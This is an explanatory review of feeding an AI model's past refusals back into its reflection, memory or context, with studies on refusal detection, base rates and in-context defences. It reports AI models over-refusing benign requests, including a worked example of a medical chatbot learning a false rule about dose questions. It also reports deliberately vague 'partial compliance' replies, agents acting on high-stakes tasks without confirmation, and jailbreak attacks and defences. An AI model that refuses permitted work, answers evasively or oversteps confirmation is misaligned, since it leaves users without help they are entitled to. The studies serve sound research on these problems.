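# Feeding Past Refusals Back into a Language Model's Reflection, and How Self-Generated Reflections Can Reinforce Errors

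## What it means to feed refusals back into a model's reflection

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, but the models sometimes refuse the wrong ones. Feeding past refusals back into a model's reflection is one way to correct these mistakes. Software records the requests a model refused, has the model write an assessment of each refusal, and supplies that assessment when later requests arrive. This should improve later decisions if the assessment is sound, but if it is wrong, the model may repeat its mistake on similar requests.

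A refusal is any reply that declines to do what the user asked, usually a stock apology followed by a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) compare the questions "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that reacts to the word "shoot" refuses both. The second refusal is a *false refusal* because the model should have answered. Many papers call the tendency to make false refusals over-refusal. The opposite error, answering a request that the model should have refused, is a *missed refusal*.

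The model's *context* is all the text it can read when it writes a reply: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes that other software has inserted. This text doesn't carry over to the next conversation unless software inserts it again. The model's *weights* do persist. These are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to any context. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights through further training on a fairly small set of examples.

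*Reflection* here means text in which a model assesses its earlier output and describes what to do next time. The term does not imply that the model has an inner life. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that models make fewer false refusals when they reason step by step about a request before answering it. That is a different technique, because the reasoning concerns the current request, whereas the loop described below works on earlier ones.

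### The loop, stage by stage

Suppose a nurse asks a medical chatbot for the largest safe daily dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). The question is sensitive because overdoses damage the liver and some people take them deliberately, but the leaflet in the packet answers it. The model refuses, and the refusal is then fed back into its reflection.

1. The system logs the request and the refusal. Together with a verdict, where there is one, they form a *refusal case*.
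2. Someone or something decides whether refusing was right. The verdict may rest on an *outside signal*, meaning evidence that the model did not write itself, such as a human label, a test result or the user's correction. Here nobody checks, and the model's own judgement stands: the refusal was correct.
3. The model writes a reflection: "questions about maximum doses signal self-harm".
4. The system stores the reflection, or adds it to a set of training examples.
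5. The reflection influences the next decision, because it sits in the context or because training on it has altered the weights.

A week later, a parent asks how much paracetamol a feverish child can have in a day. Then a pharmacist checking a prescription asks for the adult maximum. Both questions match the stored lesson, so the model refuses to answer them. The log now holds three refusals that look consistent, but all of them stem from the same mistake.

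In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) calls this danger self-reinforcing error. In his example, an agent (a language model that carries out tasks through software tools) wrongly concludes that a certain tool call always fails. It then avoids the call and never collects the evidence that would overturn the belief. Refusals seem especially prone to this error because a user who gets no answer often leaves, so the model never sees the reply that might have shown that the pharmacist was a pharmacist. One remedy Du describes is to make each reflection cite specific past episodes. In the nurse's case, a rule requiring three episodes would have blocked the reflection on the first day, but not after the conversations with the parent and the pharmacist. Du also concedes that the cited evidence may be unrepresentative.

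The reflection's other fault is that it turns a single question from one nurse into a rule about a whole class of questions. *The Memory Trap* (2026) documents the same kind of overgeneralization on tasks other than refusal. After a user asked agents to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, the agents later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking. No attacker was involved, and the failures arose both when agents wrote memories and when they acted on them. The tests covered mostly one family of models and fairly short histories.

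### Four outcomes, and what a good reflection on each contains

A model either refuses or answers, and the request is either acceptable or harmful. That gives four outcomes, each of which calls for a different reflection.

| | The request was acceptable | The request was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The model refused** | *False refusal.* A good reflection names the feature that set off the refusal, explains why it did not show harm in this case, and describes the similar requests that deserve an answer. | *Correct refusal.* A good reflection names the fact that made the request harmful and marks where the lesson stops, so that harmless neighbours still get answers. |
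| **The model answered** | *Correct answer.* Often there is nothing to write. If the wording was alarming, a good reflection records what made the request safe all the same. | *Missed refusal.* A good reflection identifies the sign of harm that the model passed over, as narrowly as the case allows. |

Two rates summarise performance. The *false refusal rate* (FRR) is the share of acceptable requests that the model refuses, and the *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but an FRR of 100%.

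The nurse's question belongs in the top left cell, but the model put it in the top right. A better reflection would have read: "The user asked for a standard safety limit and showed no intention of exceeding it. Answer such questions, with the usual warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol." With that reflection stored, the model would help both the parent and the pharmacist.

The loop can also help when the refusal was right. Suppose someone tells the chatbot they want to die tonight and asks how many tablets it would take. The model withholds the number, and a clinician who reviews the log confirms the decision. The model then writes that it refused because the person said they wanted to die, not because they mentioned a dose, and that the reply should turn to the person's safety and to immediate help. When another user later expresses the same wish less directly, the note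 can help the model recognize what it might otherwise miss. Because the note ties the refusal to intent, it does not apply to the pharmacist's question.

### The context route and the training route

*Reinjection* means putting refusal cases, or reflections on them, back into a model's context or training data. The *context route* adds them to the prompt or conversation and leaves the weights unchanged. A *reflective memory* is a store of self-written reflections that the system reads again in later attempts or sessions. The *training route* uses the refusal cases or reflections as fine-tuning data.

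A short formula separates the two. Write x for the new request, M(x) for the memories that the system retrieves for it, θ for the weights and y for the reply:

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here π_θ is the model with weights θ, and the brackets mean that the memories M are in the context with the request. The context route changes M, while the training route changes θ. An operator can therefore open M, find the sentence about maximum doses and delete it, but a lesson in the weights is, as Du points out, hard to locate and remove, and expensive to update.

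Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, combined both routes in one system. Their agent works under a guard, a separate model that judges whether events during a task are safe. After each task, the system revises its written safety notes and policies. After the first 512 tasks, it also fine-tunes the guard on the accumulated judgements and the feedback on them. Over a stream of 1,024 tasks, a version with fixed notes and a fixed guard ended in an unsafe outcome 28.42% of the time and completed 43.75% of the tasks. Revising the notes alone cut unsafe outcomes to 17.97% and raised completion to 75.20%. Training the guard as well cut unsafe outcomes to 14.01% and raised completion to 76.08%.

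Most of the improvement therefore came from the context route, at least over a stream of this length. On 300 fresh tasks, the unsafe share was 7.67% with or without the first round of guard training. On two other test sets, the trained guard caught more of the unsafe cases but recognised slightly fewer of the safe ones (88.35% on one set, down from 89.58%), a drawback that matters for refusals. The loop also ran under favourable conditions, because its feedback came from the benchmarks' own scoring, a signal the nurse's model did not have.

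### Raw refusals and reflections on them

Either route can carry the refusals themselves, word for word, or what the model wrote about them. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), formalises the difference. Raw storage keeps each record of an interaction, τ, nearly unchanged. Reflection applies a transformation, m′ = F(τ | φ), where φ stands for the evaluation criteria and m′ is the refined note. The system stores m′ as a separate entry, detached from the noise of the original record. This makes the note easy to reuse, but it also removes the information that the question came from a nurse. A note that reads "questions about maximum doses signal self-harm" doesn't show who asked, or that only one person did.

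Raw records have a different problem, called *carryover* here, which is that a behaviour already in the conversation becomes more likely to recur. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), most models refused legitimate tasks more often after seeing examples of refusals. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which concerns tool calls, cites earlier work by Yang showing that a failed attempt left in the context raises the error rate of the next try. But it argues that clearing the context also removes the diagnosis of what went wrong. Writing a reflection is in effect an attempt to keep that diagnosis and drop the rest of the record.

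Kim and Kim give some reason to think that feeding refusals back to a model can help. They split refusals in a safety dataset into the stock statement ("I'm unable to assist with that request") and the rationale that follows it, then fine-tuned small models on different combinations. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in the XSTest test set when trained on statements and rationales together, and 71% when trained on rationales alone. It answered 80% when the rationales named the specific act in the request, compared with 66% when they were vague. Training on rationales alone reduced safety only slightly. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Rationales alone also had an advantage when the examples were placed in the model's context, without changing its weights.

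These rationales came from an existing dataset and dealt with requests that really were harmful, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistaken rationales. The nurse's reflection is a mistaken rationale that is fluent and easy to apply.

### Why developers want the loop, and how close anyone has come to testing it

Human labelling is slow, and new kinds of request keep arriving. Cheng and colleagues argue that frequently retraining a large model is expensive and may damage its other abilities. A system that writes its own notes can adapt after every task without waiting for new labels. Its reflections can also give the reason for a verdict, which a label does not, and that reason may apply to cases no labeller has seen. Both advantages depend on the second stage of the loop. Doing without human labels saves money, but it also removes the most obvious check on whether the refusal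 was right.

"Feeding refusals back into reflection" describes a pattern and is not the name of any single established method. Parts of the pattern appear in several methods. Reflexion adds an agent's self-critique to its context after a failed attempt and, as *Honest Lying* (2026) observes, assumes that the critique has found the true cause. Self-Refine has a model criticise and rewrite its own draft. Constitutional AI and *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead train a model on data it generated itself under written principles or safety rules. *Membrane* (2026) comes closest to the full sequence, which it applies to a memory. Each decision by a guard is judged jailbroken (a harmful request got through), over-refusal or correct, and a model then chooses whether to create, update or delete a memory entry, or leave the memory unchanged.

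The closest experimental test is *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its agents distil lessons from their own runs, store them, and retrieve three at each step of a later task, with no change to the model's weights. Even memories drawn only from harmless tasks made agents less safe. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate on a set of harmful browser tasks rose from 37% to 51%. Replacing the memories with padding of the same length gave a rate of 38%, so the increase came from the content of the lessons rather than the longer prompt.

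The researchers then mixed in experience from 50 harmful tasks in each of two settings, web and household. The agents' memories of these tasks contained only refusals in one condition, only successful executions in another, and both in a third. They tested four models, none at today's frontier. Execution memories kept raising the attack success rate. Refusal memories kept it down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. In the household setting, mixed memories gave results between the two. Zhao and colleagues interpret the drop in completed harmless tasks as a sign of over-refusal. That is plausible, but they measured task success and did not count refusals, so some of the drop could have another cause.

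Every refusal in those memories was a correct refusal of a harmful task, yet the model still did worse on harmless tasks. Mistaken refusals would probably do at least as much damage, but no published experiment appears to have started the loop from a case like the nurse's.

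## Which refusals enter the loop, and who says they were right

A developer who wants to feed refusals back into a model first has to find them. Chat logs don't label refusals, so software must recognise them from their wording. Judging whether each refusal was right is a separate task, which most detectors don't do. For example, a detector can correctly identify that the chatbot refused the nurse's question about paracetamol without determining whether the nurse should have had an answer.

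### Recognising a refusal

Phrase matching is the method that takes the least computation. Software counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This worked acceptably on older chat models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) compared it with GPT-4's judgement on sampled replies in *OR-Bench*, a benchmark of false refusals, and found gaps of only 2.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2% for Llama 3 70B.

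Newer models phrase their replies differently, so phrase matching can miscount their refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six production models in August 2026, and two judge models from other companies labelled each reply. Phrase matching put the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 32.8%, against the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It undercounted refusals by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because that model opens its refusals conversationally. A log built by phrase matching would therefore include hundreds of GPT-5 mini's ordinary answers and omit over a third of Opus 5's refusals.

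Checks against human readers show the same weakness. On 200 replies from 32 models, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports that 93.0% of the replies flagged by a 31-phrase list were refusals, but the list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones phrased indirectly. Phrase matching does far worse on training data. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) labelled all 4.2 million examples in OpenOrca, a public dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. Judged by those labels, only 12.6% of the flags from a popular thirteen-phrase list were right (its precision), and the list found only 6.3% of the cases (its recall). Part of the gap arises because the labels also cover replies such as "the passage does not contain the answer".

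A phrase list misses some kinds of refusal more than others. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes "partial compliance", a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and contains no explicit refusal. A phrase list therefore misses it. The study's participants disliked it much less than a flat refusal, so it probably draws few complaints as well.

Even an accurate match reveals little about why the model declined. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) lists five reasons behind the replies it counts as refusals, including missing context, an inability to do the task and a judgement that the content was inappropriate. The model would learn the wrong lesson from a reflection that treats "I need more context" as a safety decision.

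A judge model, which reads both the request and the reply, handles indirect language better than phrase matching does. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard, an openly available classifier, matched the human consensus on 96.3% of replies to XSTest, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. The judge in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other (a Cohen's κ of 0.80 against 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some systems save money by combining the methods. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) uses keywords to classify the clear cases and a judge only for mixed replies, such as one that declines to write a mocking tweet but offers a kinder one.

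Judges also make mistakes, often by labelling replies as refusals when they aren't. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 replies that a small judge model had labelled as refusals, and by majority vote they rejected 136 of the labels. A rule-based screen that agreed closely with the reviewers then flagged 36.5% of all the judge's 218,901 refusal labels as probably wrong. Jordan's stronger judges disagreed with a human reader eight times, and in seven of those cases they labelled as a refusal what the human considered an answer. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the opposite error, with a Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge often failing to recognise implicit refusals on questions about bias and toxicity.

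A judge can also label the same example differently from one run to the next. Glass and Miron ran their judge over the whole corpus five times. Each pass flagged between 2.7% and 3.2% of the examples, but only 1.28% were flagged every time, so more than half of the examples flagged in any one pass were not flagged in at least one other. Keeping only the unanimous labels raised agreement with human readers from 83.3% to 92.0% on a sample weighted towards hard cases, but repetition can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

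Researchers measure the other methods against human review, but it has flaws too. Two people who labelled 150 of the CompOrca examples agreed on 96.7% of them, but both used a codebook that one of them had written. The main limit is scale. Glass and Miron had human labels for 450 examples out of 4.2 million, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used 100 human-labelled replies to validate a GPT-5.5 judge that then labelled 3,200. People mostly check the detector's accuracy rather than label the full log themselves.

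### Refusals the model never made, or made by chance

Many providers run a separate classifier that can block a request before or while the model writes its reply. Of Jordan's 7,664 prompts, the classifier blocked Opus 5 on 794, and the model refused 790. So about half of the refusals a user would see from Opus 5 came from the classifier. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from sets whose creators had labelled them benign. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 classifier blocks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none.

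If the log merges the two kinds, the system will sometimes prompt a model to explain a refusal it did not make. The model will probably supply a plausible reason because the prompt implies there is one. Storing that reason can't fix the classifier, which doesn't receive the model's notes, and it may lead the model to refuse requests it would otherwise have answered. Developers who receive the provider's error codes and stop reasons, as Jordan did, can easily avoid this by recording them with each refusal.

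Chance also complicates matters, because models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. Jordan put each refused benign prompt to the same model four more times. Between 1.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 15.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the prompts then got both refusals and answers, though a looser way of counting disputed replies raises the range to between 21.8% and 34.5%. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) found hundreds of pairs of nearly identical prompts in real chat logs where the same model had refused one and answered the other.

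A log that keeps only refusals omits any equivalent requests that the model answered. Pairing a refused request with an answered one provides useful evidence, because if the two really are equivalent, at least one of the decisions was wrong. The pair doesn't show which one, but it gives reason to doubt a reflection that explains the refusal as if the wording of the request had made it inevitable.

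### Why most of a refusal log can be wrong

Even a model that seldom refuses acceptable requests can log more false refusals than correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful. It refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 3% of the rest. Its log holds 190 correct refusals and 294 false ones (3% of 9,800), so 61% of the logged refusals are false.

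The cause is the *base rate*, the share of all requests that are harmful. Write h for that share, r for the proportion of harmful requests that the model refuses, and f for its false refusal rate. The share of the log that is error is

E = (1 − h)f / [(1 − h)f + hr]

Holding r at 95% and f at 3% but changing h gives very different logs:

| Harmful requests per 10,000 | Correct refusals | False refusals | Share of the log that is error |
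|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 297 | 76% |
| 200 | 190 | 294 | 61% |
| 500 | 475 | 285 | 38% |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 240 | 11% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 150 | 3% |

At these rates, half the refusals in the log are mistakes when about 3.1% of requests are harmful. Some systems assume their refusals were right, as the nurse's chatbot did. That assumption is correct for 97% of refusals on a test set where half the prompts are attacks, but for less than half of them on ordinary traffic with 2% harmful requests. A developer could test the loop on attacks, see good results, and then deploy it where most of its lessons come from mistakes.

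The same arithmetic affects the detectors. In Glass and Miron's corpus, WildGuard flagged 96.8% of the examples labelled noncompliant, but only 19.5% of the examples it flagged had that label. It wrongly flagged only about 5% of the compliant examples, but compliant examples outnumbered noncompliant ones by more than seventy to one. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because the corpus labels seem to miss some noncompliance.

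Missed refusals don't appear in the log. In the illustration, ten of the model's 9,516 answers are to harmful requests. Someone who checked a random thousand of those answers would expect to find about one of the ten.

### Who supplies the verdict

The model itself is the cheapest judge of whether its refusals were right, and it is available for every case. However, when it reviews a refusal, it tends to repeat the misreading that caused it. Models may also favour their own output, a problem that a later section examines. Jordan avoided this problem by never using a judge from the company whose model was being tested.

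A second model gives some independence, depending on the model. Cui and colleagues used a majority vote of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to decide whether test prompts were safe. The panel correctly classified 96.0% of the safe prompts and 84.0% of the toxic ones, compared with 94.7% and 92.0% for human experts. They rejected Claude 3 Opus for the panel because its verdicts were too conservative. A reviewer like that would approve many false refusals in a refusal loop.

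Suppose a reviewer as accurate as the panel checks the 484 refusals in the illustration. It overturns about 282 of the 294 false refusals, but also about 30 of the 190 correct ones. About 10% of the cases marked "should have answered" would then be harmful requests. This is much better than trusting every refusal, but the estimate is probably optimistic, because requests that one model wrongly refuses are likely to confuse another.

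Reviewers can also judge an answer by its superficial features. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request, in Telugu, for ways to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the permission of the person shown. One model gave a step-by-step procedure and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge model accepted the answer, citing the ethics section. If this verdict had been used in the loop, the answer would have been recorded as correct when the model should have refused.

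Users know why they asked, which neither model does. When the pharmacist complains, "I'm checking a prescription", the complaint supplies the fact that the chatbot lacked. But people with bad reasons also dislike refusals. Zheng and colleagues gave 480 participants requests with an assigned motive, either benign or malicious, and had them rate the replies. Participants preferred full answers whatever the motive, and the motive had a negligible effect on their ratings. If real users behaved similarly, and one in ten complained about a refusal whatever their purpose, the illustration would yield about 29 complaints about false refusals and 19 about correct ones. A refusal that drew a complaint would then be no more likely to be false than any other, and only what the user wrote would be informative. However, role-played malice may differ from real malice, and someone planning harm might not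 complain, to avoid drawing attention.

Other evidence suggests the same bias. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that users were more satisfied with fabricated answers than with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale. A well-explained false refusal may therefore attract fewer complaints than an unexplained correct one. Kireyev also cites a study of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies, in which ethical refusals lowered a reply's win rate from 36% to 8%.

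Many users say nothing after a refusal. Kireyev used near-identical prompts in chat logs to estimate how a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message. Refusals lowered that chance by 3 to 17 percentage points in 7 of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data. The other six showed no clear effect, and in one of them persistent users seem to have retried the refused request. The models are mostly from 2023 and 2024, but it should also be true of newer models that a developer can't take silence as agreement and that complaints come disproportionately from the more persistent users.

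Missed refusals get even less attention, because a user who asked for something harmful and got it has no reason to object, and anyone harmed by the answer usually never sees the conversation. User reports therefore push almost entirely towards answering more. A loop that relied on them would reduce false refusals but get little feedback on the harmful requests it let through. LiSA, a memory system covered later, has to deal with noisy reports of this kind.

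Human labellers can look for both errors if they check answers as well as refusals, but they need to know the subject. Cui and colleagues found that ordinary crowd workers did worse than the three-model panel because many prompts required specialist knowledge, and even their experts called 8% of toxic prompts safe. Experts are probably most useful for reviewing a random sample of the log, to estimate its error rate, and cases where the other sources disagree.

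### How OR-Bench tests for false refusals

A benchmark avoids the problem of verdicts by settling them in advance. Cui and colleagues count a refusal as false whenever "a safe and plausible answer is possible". A shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods to watch for is one of their examples. Such prompts are rare in ordinary data, so they manufactured them:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm.
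2. After removing duplicates, they had the same model rewrite each prompt into five that sound risky but have a safe answer. Their instructions ruled out fictional framings and giveaway words such as "legal".
3. The three-model panel kept the prompts that a majority judged safe. A rejected prompt got another chance: a model without safety moderation answered it, and the prompt went into the benchmark if the panel found the answer safe.

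This produced 80,000 prompts. A harder subset contains about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, and a further 600 toxic prompts are used to detect models that answer everything. The researchers estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were still toxic before the panel voted, about 1.8% of those it passed would be toxic. That figure is low partly because most of the candidates were safe to begin with.

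The toxic prompts proved necessary because most models that looked safer for refusing more of them also refused more safe prompts. Across 32 models from 2023 and 2024, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89. On the hard subset, refusal rates ranged from 3.0% for Llama 3.1 70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1. These rates overstate how often users would have met refusals, since the subset consists of prompts that models of that generation had already refused.

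Jordan's measurements from August 2026 are more recent. They cover refusals the model wrote itself and count a refusal only if both judges agreed on it. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, and StrongREJECT is a set of harmful prompts.

| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench hard subset (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
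| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

XSTest no longer separates these models, but the newer sets do. For Opus 5, the provider's classifier blocked a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts, bringing the total to 23.6%, and a further 16.3% of the StrongREJECT prompts, bringing that total to 97.1%. These totals are relevant to users, but the figures without the classifier are the relevant ones for a loop that changes only the model's notes or weights.

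These percentages can't be used as f in the formula above, because benchmark prompts are deliberately chosen to be close to the line between requests a model should answer and requests it should refuse, and most ordinary requests aren't. In some fields, such as biological research, ordinary requests are close to that line too. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts from this field, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the trials in the benign tier (12 prompts, five trials each). Refusal rates also depended on how the prompts were framed. Across all three tiers, Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% under the baseline framing and 86.7% under another. A developer would have to label a sample of a chatbot's own traffic to find out how much of its log is error.

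## What past refusals in the context do to the next answer

The simplest way to feed refusals back is to copy them word for word from the log into the model's context before the next request arrives. The model writes no reflection at this point. The copied refusals act as examples, and models tend to follow examples even without being told to.

### What a model can infer from a refusal

*In-context learning* is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its context, without changing its weights. If the context lists English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model will usually supply its French translation. In symbols, the model reads [x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x_new] and writes y_new, following whatever pattern links each input x to its output y.

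Each refusal example pairs a request with a refusal, so the output is the same every time. A list of refused harmful requests therefore fits the pattern "refuse every request" as well as it fits "refuse requests of this kind".

A common theory of in-context learning makes this more precise. As Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, set it out, the model behaves as if it were weighing possible rules θ against the examples:

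P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × P(y_k | x_k, θ)

A rule becomes more probable if it makes the replies in the examples likely. Suppose a model following the rule "refuse harmful requests" refuses 95% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while a model following "refuse everything" refuses 95% of both. Suppose also that "refuse harmful requests" starts out 99 times as probable as "refuse everything".

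Both rules make a correct refusal equally likely, so the odds between them stay at 99 to 1 however many correct refusals the context contains. Correct refusals do make both rules more probable relative to a third, "answer whatever the user asks", so "refuse everything" still becomes somewhat more probable. A false refusal has a much larger effect because it is about 32 times as likely under "refuse everything" (95% against 3%). One false refusal lowers the odds to about 3 to 1, and a second makes them about 10 to 1 in favor of "refuse everything". An example in which a harmless request gets an answer moves the odds back by a factor of about 19.

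Real models don't calculate this neatly, but the theory predicts that copying a log of refusals unsorted would make a model more cautious than copying only the correct ones. This matters for the loop because a log from ordinary traffic can contain more false refusals than correct ones. Experiments have mostly used correct refusals, so their results probably show the milder effect.

### Refusals as a defence against attacks

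Researchers originally put refusals in the context to protect models from *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) called this method in-context defence in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. They sent harmful requests without jailbreaks to Vicuna, an open chat model, and collected its refusals. They then placed one or two of these exchanges before every user's request. The examples did not need to resemble the new request.

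Example refusals worked very well against a suffix that attackers had optimised on other models. The suffix got 60% of harmful requests past Vicuna with no example refusals, 12% with one and 4% with two. For Llama 2, one example cut the rate from 21% to zero. The defence was weaker against an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request. Two examples cut Vicuna's rate only from 59% to 48%.

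Wei and colleagues also offered a theory of why so few examples suffice. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe source of text, P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S, where λ is the weight on the harmful source. Each refusal in the context shifts weight towards the safe source. Safety training has already made λ small, so one or two refusals can remove most of the weight that remains on the harmful source. However, the theory assumes that earlier conversation never changes what the safe source writes, so no number of refusals can make that source decline a harmless question. The theory therefore rules out by assumption the possibility that the model learns from past refusals to refuse everything.

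They did not test for that lesson either. They based their claim that in-context defence avoids the false alarms of filters on two general tests of ability. On one, MT-Bench, GPT-4's score even rose from 8.89 to 9.24 with two examples. But neither test contains harmless requests that sound alarming, which tend to provoke false refusals.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, later ran that check on six small open models. Outright refusals of safe prompts rose in most settings, usually by a few percentage points. On ordinary user queries, Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 1.6% to 4.3%. On XSTest's harmless prompts, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rose from 6.8% to 11.7%, though Qwen2-7B's fell from 8.0% to 6.4%. With the examples in place, three of the six models accepted fewer of XSTest's harmful prompts, but the other three accepted more, including Mistral 7B, whose acceptance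 rate rose from 28% to 35%. Those harmful prompts didn't use jailbreaks, so the result doesn't contradict what Wei and colleagues found.

Zhang and colleagues also report a result relevant to the nurse's case. With the example refusals in its context, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice health questions fell from 53% to 36%, while its accuracy in law and mathematics hardly changed. Refusing medical questions would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not count refusals on that test. The two other models they report, Mistral 7B and Qwen2-7B, showed no such drop.

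The effect of examples also depends on the developer's instructions. Wang and colleagues found that adding example exchanges raised the safety rate by 2.0% on average when the instructions gave the model a role, such as "You are a safe AI assistant". When the instructions set a task, such as "Generate safe responses", the examples lowered the rate by 6.6% on average and by 21.2% in the worst case. They suggest that examples strengthen a role but draw attention away from a task instruction. A developer therefore can't assume that refusals that helped under one set of instructions will help under another.

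### Twenty refusals before the next task

The most detailed experiment is in an appendix to *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, which studies agents that do things like pay bills or send emails. The researchers put up to 20 harmful requests in the context, each followed by a short refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that request." They wrote the refusals themselves instead of having the model generate them. They then gave the agent a new task, either harmful or ordinary.

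For comparison, the researchers used a warm-up in which the agent actually completed up to 20 ordinary tasks before the new one. They tested seven open models. They built the main benchmark, SODA, which has 400 harmful requests across 16 simulated settings, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether each agent had acted safely.

With 20 past refusals in the context, the models handled 90% to 99% of SODA's harmful requests safely, compared with 58% to 92% after 20 ordinary tasks. But the refusals had drawbacks on ordinary tasks and on AgentHarm, a separate set of 176 harmful tasks.

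| Model | Ordinary tasks refused, with 0 → 20 refusals in context | AgentHarm safety, with 0 → 20 refusals | AgentHarm safety, with 0 → 20 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% → 14.8% | 35% → 94% | 35% → 78% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% → 12.8% | 27% → 92% | 27% → 74% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% → 5.9% | 61% → 73% | 61% → 81% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% → 0.8% | 63% → 22% | 63% → 85% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% → 6.8% | 66% → 82% | 65% → 74% |
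| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7% → 20.8% | 74% → 64% | 73% → 81% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8% → 1.8% | 74% → 81% | 76% → 88% |

The two Llama models became somewhat more likely to refuse ordinary tasks when their context contained past refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 0.9% of ordinary tasks after one example refusal, 5.4% after three and 9.2% after five. Most of the increase came from these first few examples, and the rate climbed more slowly after that. Gemma 4 4B has the highest rate in the table mainly because it already refused 15.7% of ordinary tasks with nothing in its context.

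Qwen3-30B hardly refused any ordinary tasks, so it did not learn to refuse everything, yet its safety on AgentHarm collapsed. The theory above doesn't predict this, because examples of refusals should never make refusing less likely. The model may have learned too narrow a version of "requests of this kind" and treated harmful tasks unlike the examples as acceptable, but nobody has tested this.

The refusals also made the agents worse at using tools. Scores fell by an average of 4.3 points on BFCL Multi-Turn and 2.4 points on API-Bank, two tests of tool use. Some models lost much more. For example, Llama-3.1-8B fell 20 points on API-Bank, and Qwen3.5-9B fell 13 points on BFCL.

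### Why ordinary tasks had fewer side effects

After agents completed 20 warm-up tasks, their safety on AgentHarm rose by 23 points on average, and their tool-use scores barely moved. This is surprising because, if past behavior carried over, a context full of compliance should make an agent comply with the next request too, even a harmful one. The researchers don't report false refusal rates after the warm-up, but the steady tool-use scores make a large rise in false refusals unlikely.

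To find out why, they kept the ordinary requests in the context but replaced the agent's replies with stock agreement ("Sure, I can help."). Llama-3.1-8B's safety on SODA rose from 5% to 91%, compared with 58% when the agent had done the tasks. They concluded that the requests matter more than the replies, and suggest that a series of ordinary tasks activates an "agent persona" that makes the model more careful.

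However, part of that 91% probably comes from the model taking no action. The same stock replies cut Llama-3.1-8B's API-Bank score from 79% to 50%, apparently because the model started answering in words without calling any tools. An agent that calls no tools can't do much harm, so a benchmark that checks for harmful actions will score it as safe. The same effect may partly explain the high safety rates after 20 refusals.

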